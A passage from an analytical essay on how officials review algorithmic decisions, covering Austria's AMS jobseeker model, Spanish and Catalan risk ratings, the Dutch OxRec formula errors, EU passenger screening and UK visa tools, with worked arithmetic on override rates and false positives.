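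A lower score can help or harm a woman, depending on which group she starts in. She gets more support if it moves her from the high group to the middle one, but loses access to the most expensive courses if it moves her from the middle group to the low one. So a negative weight for women would not by itself prove that the AMS gave women less help, although it would be a good reason to check. The AMS could have run its model on each woman's record, once as it stood and once with only the gender changed, and counted how many women moved between groups in each direction. The same test works for care duties.

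Counsellors could at most consider whether care duties actually limit a jobseeker. For example, a father whose parents look after the children every afternoon may be available for full-time work. A counsellor who learns this has a reason to change the result. The court cases did not resolve whether the model discriminated, because they were about data protection.

### Five years of litigation

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the model as of January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority also considered the result an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR. It accepted that internal guidelines gave counsellors the final decision, but argued that nobody outside the AMS could enforce them. It also argued that counselling sessions had become shorter, so staff might routinely adopt the computed value.

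The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It considered that the counsellors made the decisions, and that the risk of some adopting the result without thinking was a separate question from the model's lawfulness. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this judgment in December 2023, two weeks after the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling. It agreed that the AMS had a sufficient legal basis to process the data, but held that the counsellor's final say did not exempt the model from Article 22, because the calculation itself could be the automated decision if the computed value largely determined a person's group.

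The Verwaltungsgerichtshof reasoned that the usual safeguards of guidelines and training might show that a jobseeker's group did not depend exclusively on the model, but that the model could still be decisive. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established how counsellors would use the result or how much weight other factors would have. It also saw no provision in the Act governing the AMS that would authorise such an automated decision, so the outcome depended heavily on what counsellors did.

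In the same judgment, the court noted that jobseekers have no legal claim to a particular support plan or to the measures in it. This makes the counsellor more important, because a jobseeker who is never offered a course has little to appeal against, unlike a person who loses a benefit.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided in favour of the AMS. According to PPC Land, the court found that counsellors were authorised or even obliged to depart from the computed value in individual cases. They would always hold a personal interview first, and they could see an explanation of the classification. If they doubted the classification, they could ask a designated colleague in the regional office to check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Management could track the changes and step in if a counsellor routinely accepted the results.

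The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, says the decision supports the tool's continued use. But the AMS had to delete the model and its data in autumn 2020, and lost almost all of the roughly €2.5 million it had invested. AMS head Johannes Kopf said after the ruling that the AMS would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

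### Discretion on paper and in the office

The Austrian court ruled favourably on a review process that never went into compulsory use. It saw no indication that counsellors would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. The AMS pilot, which had run since late 2018, could have provided better evidence, but PPC Land's account of the ruling gives no figure for how often counsellors changed a result. Polish staff also had the power to make the final decision, and before the statistics came in, one could have argued just as confidently that they would use that power.

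Still, the Austrian design was better in several respects:

| | Poland | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker's formal power | To accept or refuse the profile | To change the result, with a duty to do so if her own assessment differs |
| Information about the result | Scoring treated as confidential | Explanation of the classification, and a colleague who can check it |
| What management looked for | Reasons for changed profiles | Counsellors who routinely accept the result |
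| If the jobseeker disagrees | No specific right to challenge the profile | Counsellor must record the disagreement; each office has an ombudsman |
| Lowest group | Little help in practice | Nearly all measures, except expensive specialised training |
| Evidence of use | Just under 1% overridden, plus workarounds | A pilot, with no override rate reported |

The most important difference may be in monitoring. Both services could see who changed results. In Poland, this meant that a caseworker might have to defend a change. The Austrian plan was to look for counsellors who never changed a result, which puts pressure on them to make changes. A counsellor who knows that her manager dislikes routine acceptance might then change a few results at random to look independent. Sampling both changed and unchanged cases, as the EDPS recommends, would reduce that risk.

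The Austrian plan did not clearly give counsellors enough time to assess the results. The data protection authority had raised this problem in 2020, but the court had treated it as irrelevant to the model's lawfulness. In Poland, lack of time was the main reason staff let results stand. Counsellors cannot fulfil a duty to form an independent judgment if the appointment is too short, and reading an explanation of the score also takes time. We would expect Austrian counsellors to have overridden more results than their Polish colleagues, but perhaps not many more in busy offices.

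Kopf also said that one would probably use AI today instead of the old regression calculations. A newer model might predict employment more accurately, but a regression with ten inputs is easier for a caseworker to review because the service can tell her how much each input contributed. If she sees that a long career gap lowered someone's score, and knows that he spent those years recovering from an illness he no longer has, she can explain why the result is wrong for him. Unless the service could give her equally specific reasons for a newer model's results, she would be less able to notice the cases in which it fails, even if it were more accurate overall.

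## Police and prison risk ratings

In Poland, a jobseeker could miss out on a training course if a caseworker accepted a wrong profile. Police, prison and probation staff use similar software to rate how dangerous a person is, and their mistakes can do far more harm. If an officer underestimates how dangerous a violent man is, the man may kill his former partner. A prisoner may lose months or years of freedom because staff rated him too dangerous.

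As with a jobseeker's profile, a single outcome cannot show that a risk rating was wrong. Mistakes in producing the rating are easier to establish. An officer may enter a wrong answer, the formula may leave out something important, or programmers may copy the formula incorrectly. Inspectors found that Dutch probation staff had worked for seven years with faults of the last two kinds.

### How VioGén rates danger

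Spanish police have used VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for tracking cases of violence against women by current or former partners, since 2007. In September 2026 it held 111,166 active and supervised cases, according to Baena's *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (2026).

An officer fills in a questionnaire using the woman's account and information from police records, relatives and other professionals. The software gives each answer a preset weight, and the sum of the weights determines the risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén from its early stages, called this a "simple algorithm" but declined to disclose the formula. Officers later complete a second form to see whether the danger has changed.

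For most of its history, VioGén had five risk levels: "not appreciated" (no risk detected), low, medium, high and extreme. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home. At the extreme level, police now protect her around the clock, according to El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026). Police must take certain measures at each level, so the rating determines much of what they do next.

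Under the protocols in force before 2025, officers could raise the computed level if they saw more danger, but they could not lower it. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic level in 95% of cases, and officials later gave about the same figure to the New York Times, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduced. The Ministerio del Interior's *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020) describes the rating as an estimate that helps the professional decide.

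The algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas disagrees, and in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the 95% that the system decides which protection a woman gets. As with the Polish override rate, the percentage alone doesn't prove this, but it does limit how many dangerous cases officers can have moved up from a low rating.

### What a low rating has meant

Eticas found that 45% of cases received the lowest risk level. According to ministry figures in the New York Times article, about 8% of the women at that level, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm. At these rates, 450 of every 1,000 women would get the lowest rating, and 36 of those would report further harm. If officers raised 5% of the 450 ratings (about 22) at random, they would reach about two of the 36 women. Even if they were three times better than chance, they would reach only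 five or six.

The article also reports that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been rated at one of the two lowest risk levels. This is a serious failure to identify women in mortal danger, but it does not make the ratings worthless. If, for example, 80% of all assessed women were at those two levels, women with higher ratings would have been killed at about three times the rate of the others, despite receiving more protection.

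In another article in the AI Incident Database, the ministry defends the system to a reporter by saying that it rests on a study of 600,000 real cases and is constantly revised. In a published validation of its two-stage assessment, researchers followed 6,613 new cases for six months and judged the procedure suitable. Such a study can show that women with higher ratings suffer more repeat violence on average, but not that officers recognise the exceptions. The head of VioGén, Belén Crego, points to a fall of more than 20% in such killings since official statistics began, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026). Spain also passed a major law against this violence in 2004 and set up specialised courts, so VioGén can account for only part of the fall.

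Women could correct some ratings, but only 35% of those in the Eticas audit knew their score. Of the women interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén. Eticas had to audit the system from outside, using interviews and reverse engineering, because the ministry never accepted its offer of a free internal audit.

### When only upward changes are allowed

Allowing officers only to raise a rating makes sense if a missed danger is much worse than unnecessary protection. The condition for useful review given earlier, e·d > (1−e)·f, counts both errors equally. If a missed danger is w times as bad as a false alarm, the condition becomes

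w·e·d > (1−e)·f

Here e is the share of women at the lowest level who will suffer further violence, d is the share of those women whose rating officers raise, and f is the share of the other women at that level whose rating officers raise. If e is 8%, raising ratings at random (d = f) is worthwhile once w exceeds 11.5, assuming that the extra protection works and the police have the staff to provide it. Many people would set w higher than that. But this is an argument for giving more protection to everyone at the lowest level, which does not require officers to guess who needs it.

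The ministry has since done something like this, launching new software, VioGén-2, in October 2024 and a new protocol in mid-2025 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025). The new model abolishes the "not appreciated" level, leaving four levels, according to El Periódico de Ceuta. A woman who would once have received that rating should now get at least the compulsory measures for low risk, whatever the officer thinks of her case. The protocol also provides for special handling of complex cases, such as men who have abused several women, and for alerts to judges and prosecutors when violence may become lethal (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025).

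A low rating does not guarantee safety. In January 2026 a man in Alhaurín el Grande killed a 33-year-old woman whom police had rated as low-risk. The ministry plans to revise the questionnaire and add indicators such as digital violence, attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the children. López Ossorio called attempted strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence in cases with previous physical violence, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). Until the questionnaire gives it separate weight, an officer who hears of such an attempt has a specific reason to raise the risk level, which is more useful than a general instruction to be vigilant.

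The rule leaves false alarms uncorrected until the next reassessment. Meanwhile, the man may face restrictions, because judges can use the rating when deciding on a restraining order. The police also spend time on the case that another woman may need more.

### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026) explain in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that RisCanvi's statistical model uses 43 inputs. Twenty are fixed, such as the prisoner's age at first offence, and 23 can change during the sentence, such as education. The model produces a low, medium or high rating, which psychologists, social workers and lawyers use in their evaluations. Judges consider these evaluations when deciding on parole, and prisons use the ratings to design rehabilitation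 programmes and decide how strictly to hold a prisoner.

Staff may disagree with RisCanvi's rating in either direction, but their evaluation matches it in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. It is less clear why they agree. An external audit by Eticas found that front-line staff were confused about how RisCanvi reaches the final risk level. Eticas's head, Gemma Galdon Clavell, told Euronews (2024) that nobody measures how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who helped design the tool, replied that it reduces mistaken releases and helps the different professions work together.

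The audits of RisCanvi seem to contradict each other, but their findings can be compatible. Eticas concluded that RisCanvi lacks the required reliability and fairness. The Catalan Justice Department told the newspaper Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found "a robust predictive capacity", comparable to similar tools abroad. Singh and Castillo cite a 2024 external audit that found a high rate of missed reoffenders and different false positive rates for Spanish and foreign prisoners. A model may rank prisoners by risk roughly correctly while the threshold for "high" risk is so high that many future reoffenders fall below it. Its false positive rate may also differ between groups.

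Staff are badly placed to discover either problem. They are supposed to assess each prisoner every six months, but the gaps are often longer, and complete records are reliably available only near the end of a sentence. The current model also does not guarantee that progress in rehabilitation lowers the score, so a psychologist who knows that a prisoner has changed may have to argue against an unchanged score.

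### OxRec and seven years of wrong formulas

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and courts on suspects and offenders. Since 2018 its officers have had to use OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that uses 13 characteristics to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years. They applied it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined the software in 2025. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, describes three programming faults that had been there from the start. Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so the software rated prisoners too low and everyone else too high. They had also entered the wrong weight for drug problems (0.512 instead of 0.571). Finally, the software treated people imprisoned for less than six months as non-prisoners, but this had no further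 effect because the formulas were swapped.

The method also had problems. The weights came from Swedish prisoners released in the 2000s, but the service also applied them to Dutch suspects. It defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently from the original study. When it dropped severe mental illness from the form, it treated everyone as not having it instead of recalculating the other weights.

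The inspectorate ran the formula with and without these defects on every possible combination of answers:

| Risk category produced | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are shares of possible combinations, some of which are far more common among real people than others. The inspectorate did not count actual cases or trace the effects on advice and sentences. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), nevertheless refers to approximately a quarter of recommendations, which is a stronger claim than the simulation supports.

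### Why probation officers did not find the faults

Probation officers' final judgment differed from OxRec's category in 22% of cases, a far higher rate than that at which Spanish police departed from their own system's rating. Nothing suggests that these were the same cases as the 21% in which OxRec's category was wrong. If the departures were unrelated to the errors, officers would have changed only about 47 of the 212 wrong categories in every 1,000 assessments, and some of those in the wrong direction.

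The swapped formulas were almost impossible to spot in a single file. Where the defects lowered the estimate of general reoffending, they lowered it by an average of 4.9 percentage points. An officer who sees 34% on her screen cannot tell from an interview that it should be 39%. She would need the outcomes of about 370 people to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence. The service made that many assessments in about three days. If it had regularly compared predictions with later convictions, separately for prisoners and non-prisoners, it would probably have seen the pattern within a few years. It never did so, and its software tests were too weak to catch the fault.

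Officers had a better chance of noticing that the form had no question about mental illness. An officer who had just interviewed a man with psychosis could notice the gap and give his psychosis as a reason for a higher rating. But the software did not show officers the weights, and nobody had explained the formula well enough for them to know when to distrust it.

The training also discouraged her. A podcast for staff compared their judgment without OxRec to tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who thought the risk was medium when OxRec rated it low should check whether the score was only a point or two below the threshold, and adjust her judgment accordingly. The software displayed the score immediately before asking for her conclusion, so she could not commit to one before seeing it. Two of the five officers' comments in the inspectorate's interviews were that OxRec counted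 as much as their own estimate and that it meant they had to think less.

In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, had also warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The service answered that the form did not ask about ethnicity, and took no steps to measure the effect. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, the service has since paused OxRec and intends to bring it back after making the improvements. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026.

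How much officers contribute also matters for whether the tool is legal. The AI Act bans AI systems that predict crimes solely from a person's profile. The inspectorate considers OxRec exempt from the ban because the officer's final estimate does not rest on profiling alone. It classes the tool as a high-risk system, which would have to meet most of the Act's requirements by August 2030. The service denied that OxRec was AI, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) starts from that dispute. If the inspectorate is right, evidence that officers merely adopt the score would cast doubt on the tool's legality.

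### Who answers for a changed rating

An official who changes a rating becomes personally connected with what happens next. How much this exposes her depends on the direction of the change:

| The official's choice | If it turns out badly | Who is likely to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a low rating | Someone suffers violence | Partly the official, who can point to the system |
| Raises a low rating | A harmless person faces restrictions, or police time is wasted | Usually nobody, because the mistake rarely becomes visible |
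| Accepts a high rating | A harmless person stays in prison | Usually nobody, for the same reason |
| Lowers a high rating | Someone suffers violence | The official, by name |

Suppose a prison psychologist believes that a prisoner rated high has only a 10% chance of committing another serious crime. If she lowers the rating and he leaves prison, there is a one in ten chance of an inquiry into why she overruled the computer. If she leaves the rating alone, only he bears the consequences. She may therefore find it safer not to change the rating, even if lowering it would be right nine times out of ten. Having to justify every departure from the computer's rating gives her another reason to leave it alone.

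There is little direct evidence that officials accept risk ratings for fear of blame. Martínez Cristóbal, a scholar at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos who studied VioGén and RisCanvi, links these tools to professionals disregarding their own judgment, and also discusses fear of liability. A commentator in Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) claims that VioGén lets officers believe later violence is not their fault. Neither measured how often officials accept a rating for that reason. Polish caseworkers' fear of their supervisors makes this explanation plausible, though the stakes there were much lower.

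Fear of blame also can't fully explain how officers treat the ratings. Spanish officers rarely raised them, even though doing so could have protected them, since nobody is likely to criticise an officer for guarding a woman too well. One likely reason is that a higher rating commits their unit to compulsory protection, which takes staff. Another is that accepting the rating already gives them a fair defence against blame.

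An institution can take some of this burden off the individual. Singh and Castillo found many models of nearly equal accuracy that sometimes disagreed about the same prisoner. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest rating that any of these models produces. Psychologists would then not have to take personal responsibility for lowering a rating when the choice is really between equally good models. The policy will also miss some people who go on to reoffend, a real drawback for a tool already criticised for this, but the prison authority would be answerable for it.

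### Outcomes that arrive late or never

People improve at prediction when they find out soon afterwards whether they were right. Dutch probation officers often never learn whether someone they assessed has reoffended. The probation service saw OxRec partly as a remedy, because its score would give officers objective information about similar people. But the score was only another prediction, so it couldn't show officers whether their own had been right. When their estimates differed from OxRec's, officers were encouraged to learn from a score that was wrong, which moved their judgment towards the software's error.

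In Catalonia, RisCanvi defines reoffending over a five-year period, and by the time anyone knows whether a person reoffended, the psychologist may have changed jobs. A return to prison is not enough to establish reoffending, because the new sentence may be for a crime committed before the first sentence. Checking this means applying complicated legal rules to each record, which the authorities do not do regularly.

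The outcomes that officials do learn about are also one-sided. Suppose 100 prisoners are rated high risk, and 40 of them would reoffend if released. Staff lower the rating for ten, chosen no better than at random, and those ten leave prison. Four reoffend, and colleagues hear about it. The other 90 stay inside, including 54 who would have committed no further crime, but nobody can identify them. Because staff see only the mistaken releases, they learn to be stricter than the facts justify.

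If a woman is under guard and her former partner stays away, police cannot tell whether they prevented an attack or overestimated the danger. A killing after a low rating is obvious and makes the news, but it is still a poor basis for learning. An officer may never have such a case, and an inquiry into one death does not show which of the thousands of similar ratings were too low.

Some of this feedback would now be easy to provide. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies the Catalan rules for reoffending, and its labels exactly matched the official ones for releases between 2010 and 2015. They then used it to build a set of more than 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data. The prison service could run such a program every year and show each team whether the people it had assessed reoffended after release, with separate figures for ratings that staff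 had kept, raised and lowered. The results would still not cover people who stayed in prison, but staff would at least learn about those they were right to release.

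## Human checks on border and visa screening

An official who screens air passengers can often settle a case the same day, whereas a probation officer may wait years to find out whether her estimate was right, if she ever does. The screening official mainly needs to know whether the traveller is the person named in a police alert. Border authorities also use software for harder questions, such as whether a visa applicant poses a risk or which immigration case staff should pursue next.

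### How the EU screens air passengers

Airlines flying into or out of the EU must send their passenger name records (PNR) to a Passenger Information Unit in the member state concerned. These records contain booking data, including names, routes, payment details and baggage. The unit may use them only to fight terrorism and serious crime.

Software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects, and can also compare it with criteria the unit has set in advance. The European Commission's review of the system (2020) gives examples from national authorities: a ticket from a travel agency that traffickers are known to use, a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

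If either comparison produces a hit, an official must review it individually. The unit passes the hit to the police or customs only if the official confirms it. The police and customs may not take a decision that seriously affects the passenger based only on the automated result.

Many hits are cases of mistaken identity. The 2021 article *Passenger data at German police* reports that similarly spelled names often cause hits and that booking data frequently lack a date of birth.

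### What the EU Court requires of the reviewer

The Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's passenger data law. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the EU directive behind that law, but only on a narrow reading. The Court acknowledged a "fairly substantial" number of false positives and held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by humans.

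Some of the Court's conditions limit what the software may send to the reviewer. The unit may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert. Its criteria must take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances and must not disadvantage protected groups, even indirectly. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human involvement. If nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, individual review may become pointless and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result.

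Member states must also give reviewers clear rules, and the unit must set objective criteria for confirming a hit. The reviewer must check whether the passenger may be involved in a relevant crime and whether the result is discriminatory. If she finds no grounds for reasonable suspicion, she must drop the hit. The unit must document the review. If her result differs from the software's, the police must give preference to hers.

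This gives the reviewer a stronger position than most of the officials discussed so far, because she can end the matter by rejecting the hit and needs grounds to confirm it. But the Court did not set a minimum share of wrong hits that reviewers must catch.

### What the rejected hits show

The CJEU noted that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people whom the software identified turned out on review to be wrong hits. It took this from the Commission's document, whose rounded percentages imply a slightly lower share for 2019. German figures vary much more:

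| | Hits | Passed on after review | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% of passengers | 84% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% of passengers | 81% |
| Germany, 2019 | 111,588 | 1,960 | 98% |
| Germany, 2024 (databases only) | 207,409 | about 90,000 | 57% |

The German figures for 2019 come from *Passenger data at German police*, and those for 2024 come from a paper from the German parliament, the Bundestag.

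Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, use passenger screening as an example of human oversight and list three common objections to relying on it: reviewers may trust the system too much, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it. The first objection looks weak here because officials reject four out of five hits. For every million passengers in 2019, the software flagged about 5,900 and officials passed on about 1,100, so review kept some 4,800 people from coming to the attention of the police.

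But the share of rejected hits, like any override rate, counts useful and mistaken rejections together. We can't tell from it how many of the 1,100 were also wrong hits, or how many of the 4,800 deserved a closer look.

The fall in Germany's rejection rate from 98% to 57% is just as ambiguous. The software may have become better at telling people with similar names apart, the reviewers may have become less strict, or the authorities may have changed how they counted. To find out, someone would have to re-examine samples of both the hits officials passed on and the hits they rejected.

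The totals also don't show any differences between groups. If the software confuses similar names, people who share a surname with someone on a watch list will get more false hits, and sharing a surname is more likely in communities that have fewer of them. Reviewers might clear all these passengers without noticing the pattern. The unit could compare false hits by nationality, which the travel data include. Ethnic origin is much harder to compare, because the directive forbids the unit from processing data that reveal it.

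### Why most hits are false alarms

When the people a system looks for are very rare, even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. In an invented example, the police need to examine 100 out of a million passengers. The software flags 99% of those 100 and 0.5% of everyone else. Reviewers then reject 95% of the false hits and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones.

| Invented example | People the police need to examine | Everyone else | Share who need examining |
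|---|---|---|---|
| All passengers | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the software | 99 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Passed on after review | about 94 | about 250 | 27% |

The software is wrong about very few passengers, yet 98% of its hits are false, because half a percent of a million people is far more than 100. If p is the share of passengers who need examining, s the share of them whom the software flags, and a the share of everyone else whom it flags, then the share of hits that are correct is

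p·s / (p·s + (1−p)·a)

For half of the hits to be correct, the software would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent passenger in 10,000.

The reviewers in the example do excellent work and reject 93% of all hits, a higher share than in the EU figures, yet nearly three quarters of the people they pass on are innocent. A high rejection rate can therefore still leave many errors.

The example also shows a weakness in the earlier formula for whether review lowers the error rate. A reviewer who rejected every hit without reading it would be right 98% of the time, but the system would never find anyone. Even a conscientious official sees only about one true hit in 50, so after a long run of false hits she may come to expect the next one to be false and become too quick to disagree with the software.

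EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, a comment from a network of digital rights groups, cites the five-in-six figure as ample evidence that the system is unsuitable. We think the figure is not enough on its own, because almost any search for rare people among millions would have a similar rate of false hits. A better test would compare the number of serious offenders the police would otherwise have missed with the harm to innocent people whom reviewers failed to clear. Arrest figures provide only part of this comparison. German authorities arrested 1,525 people in 2024 after screening 153.7 million passengers, or about one in 100,000, according to heise online's *BKA*, but some of those arrested might have been caught at passport control anyway.

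### A visa rating that changed how closely staff looked

From 2015 to 2020 the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that gave visa applicants a green, amber or red rating, based partly on their nationality. An official still decided each application. Palmiotto reports that the Home Office argued the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

The rating still affected how officials worked. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by the claimants' barristers, says staff examined applications from "suspect" nationalities more intensively and sceptically, and took longer to decide them.

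Closer scrutiny can make a rating look correct even if it was baseless. Suppose that one in ten applications deserves refusal in both the red and the green group. Officials read red applications closely and find nine out of ten of these cases, but they read green ones quickly and find only four out of ten. They will refuse 9% of red applicants and 4% of green ones without wrongly refusing anyone. Anyone who compares the two rates will conclude that red applicants are more than twice as risky.

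The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity that challenged the tool, said this kind of bias reinforced itself. In a report by the immigration law site EIN, it said refusals of a nationality fed back into that nationality's risk score. If that is right, officials' decisions strengthened the bias they were supposed to correct. Officials could grant visas to applicants rated red, but they had little reason to recheck the applications rated green that they had read quickly.

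JCWI argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act and irrational under common law, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, so no court ruled on it. The department's lawyers wrote that the withdrawal did not mean it accepted the allegations, as quoted in Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. Palmiotto notes that the tool's full details remain unknown.

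The Home Office promised to complete a redesign by 30 October 2020, according to Computer Weekly (2020). More than two years later, the borders inspectorate found staff using an "interim workflow routing solution" for visit visas (ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*). The tool's name, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, suggests that it sorts applications by difficulty instead of risk. That would be an improvement as long as staff don't treat complexity as a sign of dishonesty.

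### Recommending the next immigration case

The Home Office has another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), that recommends cases for action. The department described it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, as a set of business rules. The rules include or exclude records based on certain conditions and recommend which immigration action staff could consider next. The tool is meant to save caseworkers from searching for their next case.

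The streaming tool influenced an official before she reached her own decision on a visa. IPIC gives her a recommendation that she can accept or reject, so it is at least possible to record her disagreement. Whether she will disagree depends partly on how much work it takes to reject the recommendation.

According to unconfirmed reports, staff had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. A related difference is better documented. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis of documents disclosed by the Home Office, says that staff have longer to change a decision to reject a recommendation than a decision to accept one. The campaign group fears that officials with heavy backlogs will rubber-stamp recommendations because this is much easier than examining them critically.

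Officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, perhaps for a harmless reason, such as that an accepted recommendation quickly leads to the next step. But if the recommended action is enforcement, a mistaken acceptance is probably worse for the migrant than a mistaken rejection, and officials have less time to undo it.

If staff did have to justify only the recommendations they reject, they could end up rejecting far fewer. A caseworker who receives 60 recommendations a day and has doubts about 12 would need an hour to explain 12 rejections at five minutes each. She would probably reject only the ones she felt sure were wrong. The files would then contain reasons for every rejection and for none of the acceptances, so a manager looking for poor decisions would have much more to criticise in the rejections.

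Asking reviewers to explain why they reject a system's result helps developers find faulty rules. Asking for a brief reason whether they agree or disagree would keep this benefit without making agreement the easier choice. Passenger screening comes close to asking for reasons only when reviewers agree, since they need objective grounds to confirm a hit.

In August 2025 the group complained to the ICO about the Home Office's recommendation tools, as it reports in *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025).

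### Checking a match and checking a prediction

When a passenger triggers a hit against a police database, an official has to establish whether the passenger is the person in the alert. This is a matter of existing fact, so she can look for evidence that the software did not use. If the software matched two names, she can compare dates of birth. Adults' dates of birth are spread over some 60 years, so two people who merely share a name will have the same one only about once in 20,000 cases. This one extra fact can settle most of these hits, and a passport number or photograph can help with the rest.

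A prediction gives her much less to check:

| Output | What the official must judge | What she can check now | When an error becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger matches an alert | Is this the same person? | Date of birth, passport number, photograph | Often before the flight lands |
| Passenger fits travel criteria | Might this person be involved in serious crime? | Whether the booking details are right and have an innocent explanation | Sometimes after a search, often never |
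| Visa applicant has a red rating | Will this person break the rules? | Whether the documents are genuine | After the visit, or never if she refuses the visa |
| Software recommends a case | Should staff pursue this case next? | Whether the recorded facts are still correct | Rarely, because priorities involve judgment |

An official can verify that a visa applicant's bank statement is genuine, but she can't learn from it whether he will go home when his visa expires. She can correct a prediction based on a factual error, but if all the facts are right, she can only compare her own forecast with the software's.

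Criteria for finding smugglers fall in between. Whether a passenger is carrying drugs is a fact, but the official who reviews the hit cannot see inside his suitcase. Customs officers can search it at the airport and tell her what they found. She would then learn which hits to trust, but she still wouldn't find out about the smugglers she had cleared.

Matches are easier to review only if the official has independent evidence. The London police officers were also checking identity when they greatly overestimated the accuracy of face-recognition matches. A second look at two similar faces adds little to the software's comparison. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches also adds little if both officials see only the same two pictures.

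An official who receives only the alert and the booking can tell whether the passenger is the person listed in a police database, but has little means of judging whether the police were right to list him. The CJEU requires authorities to enter people in these databases on objective and non-discriminatory grounds, but EDRi doubts that any police database meets this standard.

The EU's rejection figures combine database hits with hits against travel criteria. Reviewers may have rejected most of the wrong hits by comparing dates of birth, which would be weak evidence of how well they judge a suspicious route or an unusual suitcase. Passenger Information Units could publish separate figures for the two kinds of hit, along with what police and customs found when they followed up confirmed hits.

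## Discrimination that a single case file does not show

A border official can use a passenger's date of birth to discover that the software has confused two people. To discover that the software flags one group more often than another, someone has to compare all the cases, including people the software never flagged, because a single file does not show this pattern.

### The missing denominator

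Suppose an authority's software screens 10,000 people. It flags 100 of the 1,000 people in group A (10%) and 450 of the 9,000 in group B (5%), so it flags people in group A twice as often. The reviewer receives 550 files, 18% of them from group A. She could keep a tally and arrive at this figure herself, but she can't interpret it until she knows how many people in each group the software screened:

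| Group A's share of the 10,000 people screened | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B | Group A compared with group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | Twice as often |
| 18% | 5.5% | 5.5% | Equally often |
| 30% | 3.3% | 6.4% | About half as often |

She would have the same 550 files on her desk in all three cases.

Population figures may not be enough for a reviewer who handles only part of the caseload. If ten reviewers share the files, each gets 55, about ten of them from group A. Equal treatment would produce five or six, but about one reviewer in ten would still get nine or more by chance. A reviewer who noticed ten therefore could not be confident that anything was wrong.

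A higher flag rate also does not prove discrimination, because group A's claims might contain more errors. To find out whether they do, the authority needs to know what it would have found among the people it did not check.

### How the Dutch student grant check worked

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. In 2024 a vocational student living away from home got €296.51 a month, compared with €90.85 for one living with their parents, according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024). Some students registered at another address but still lived with their parents, so the Education Executive Agency (DUO) ran checks.

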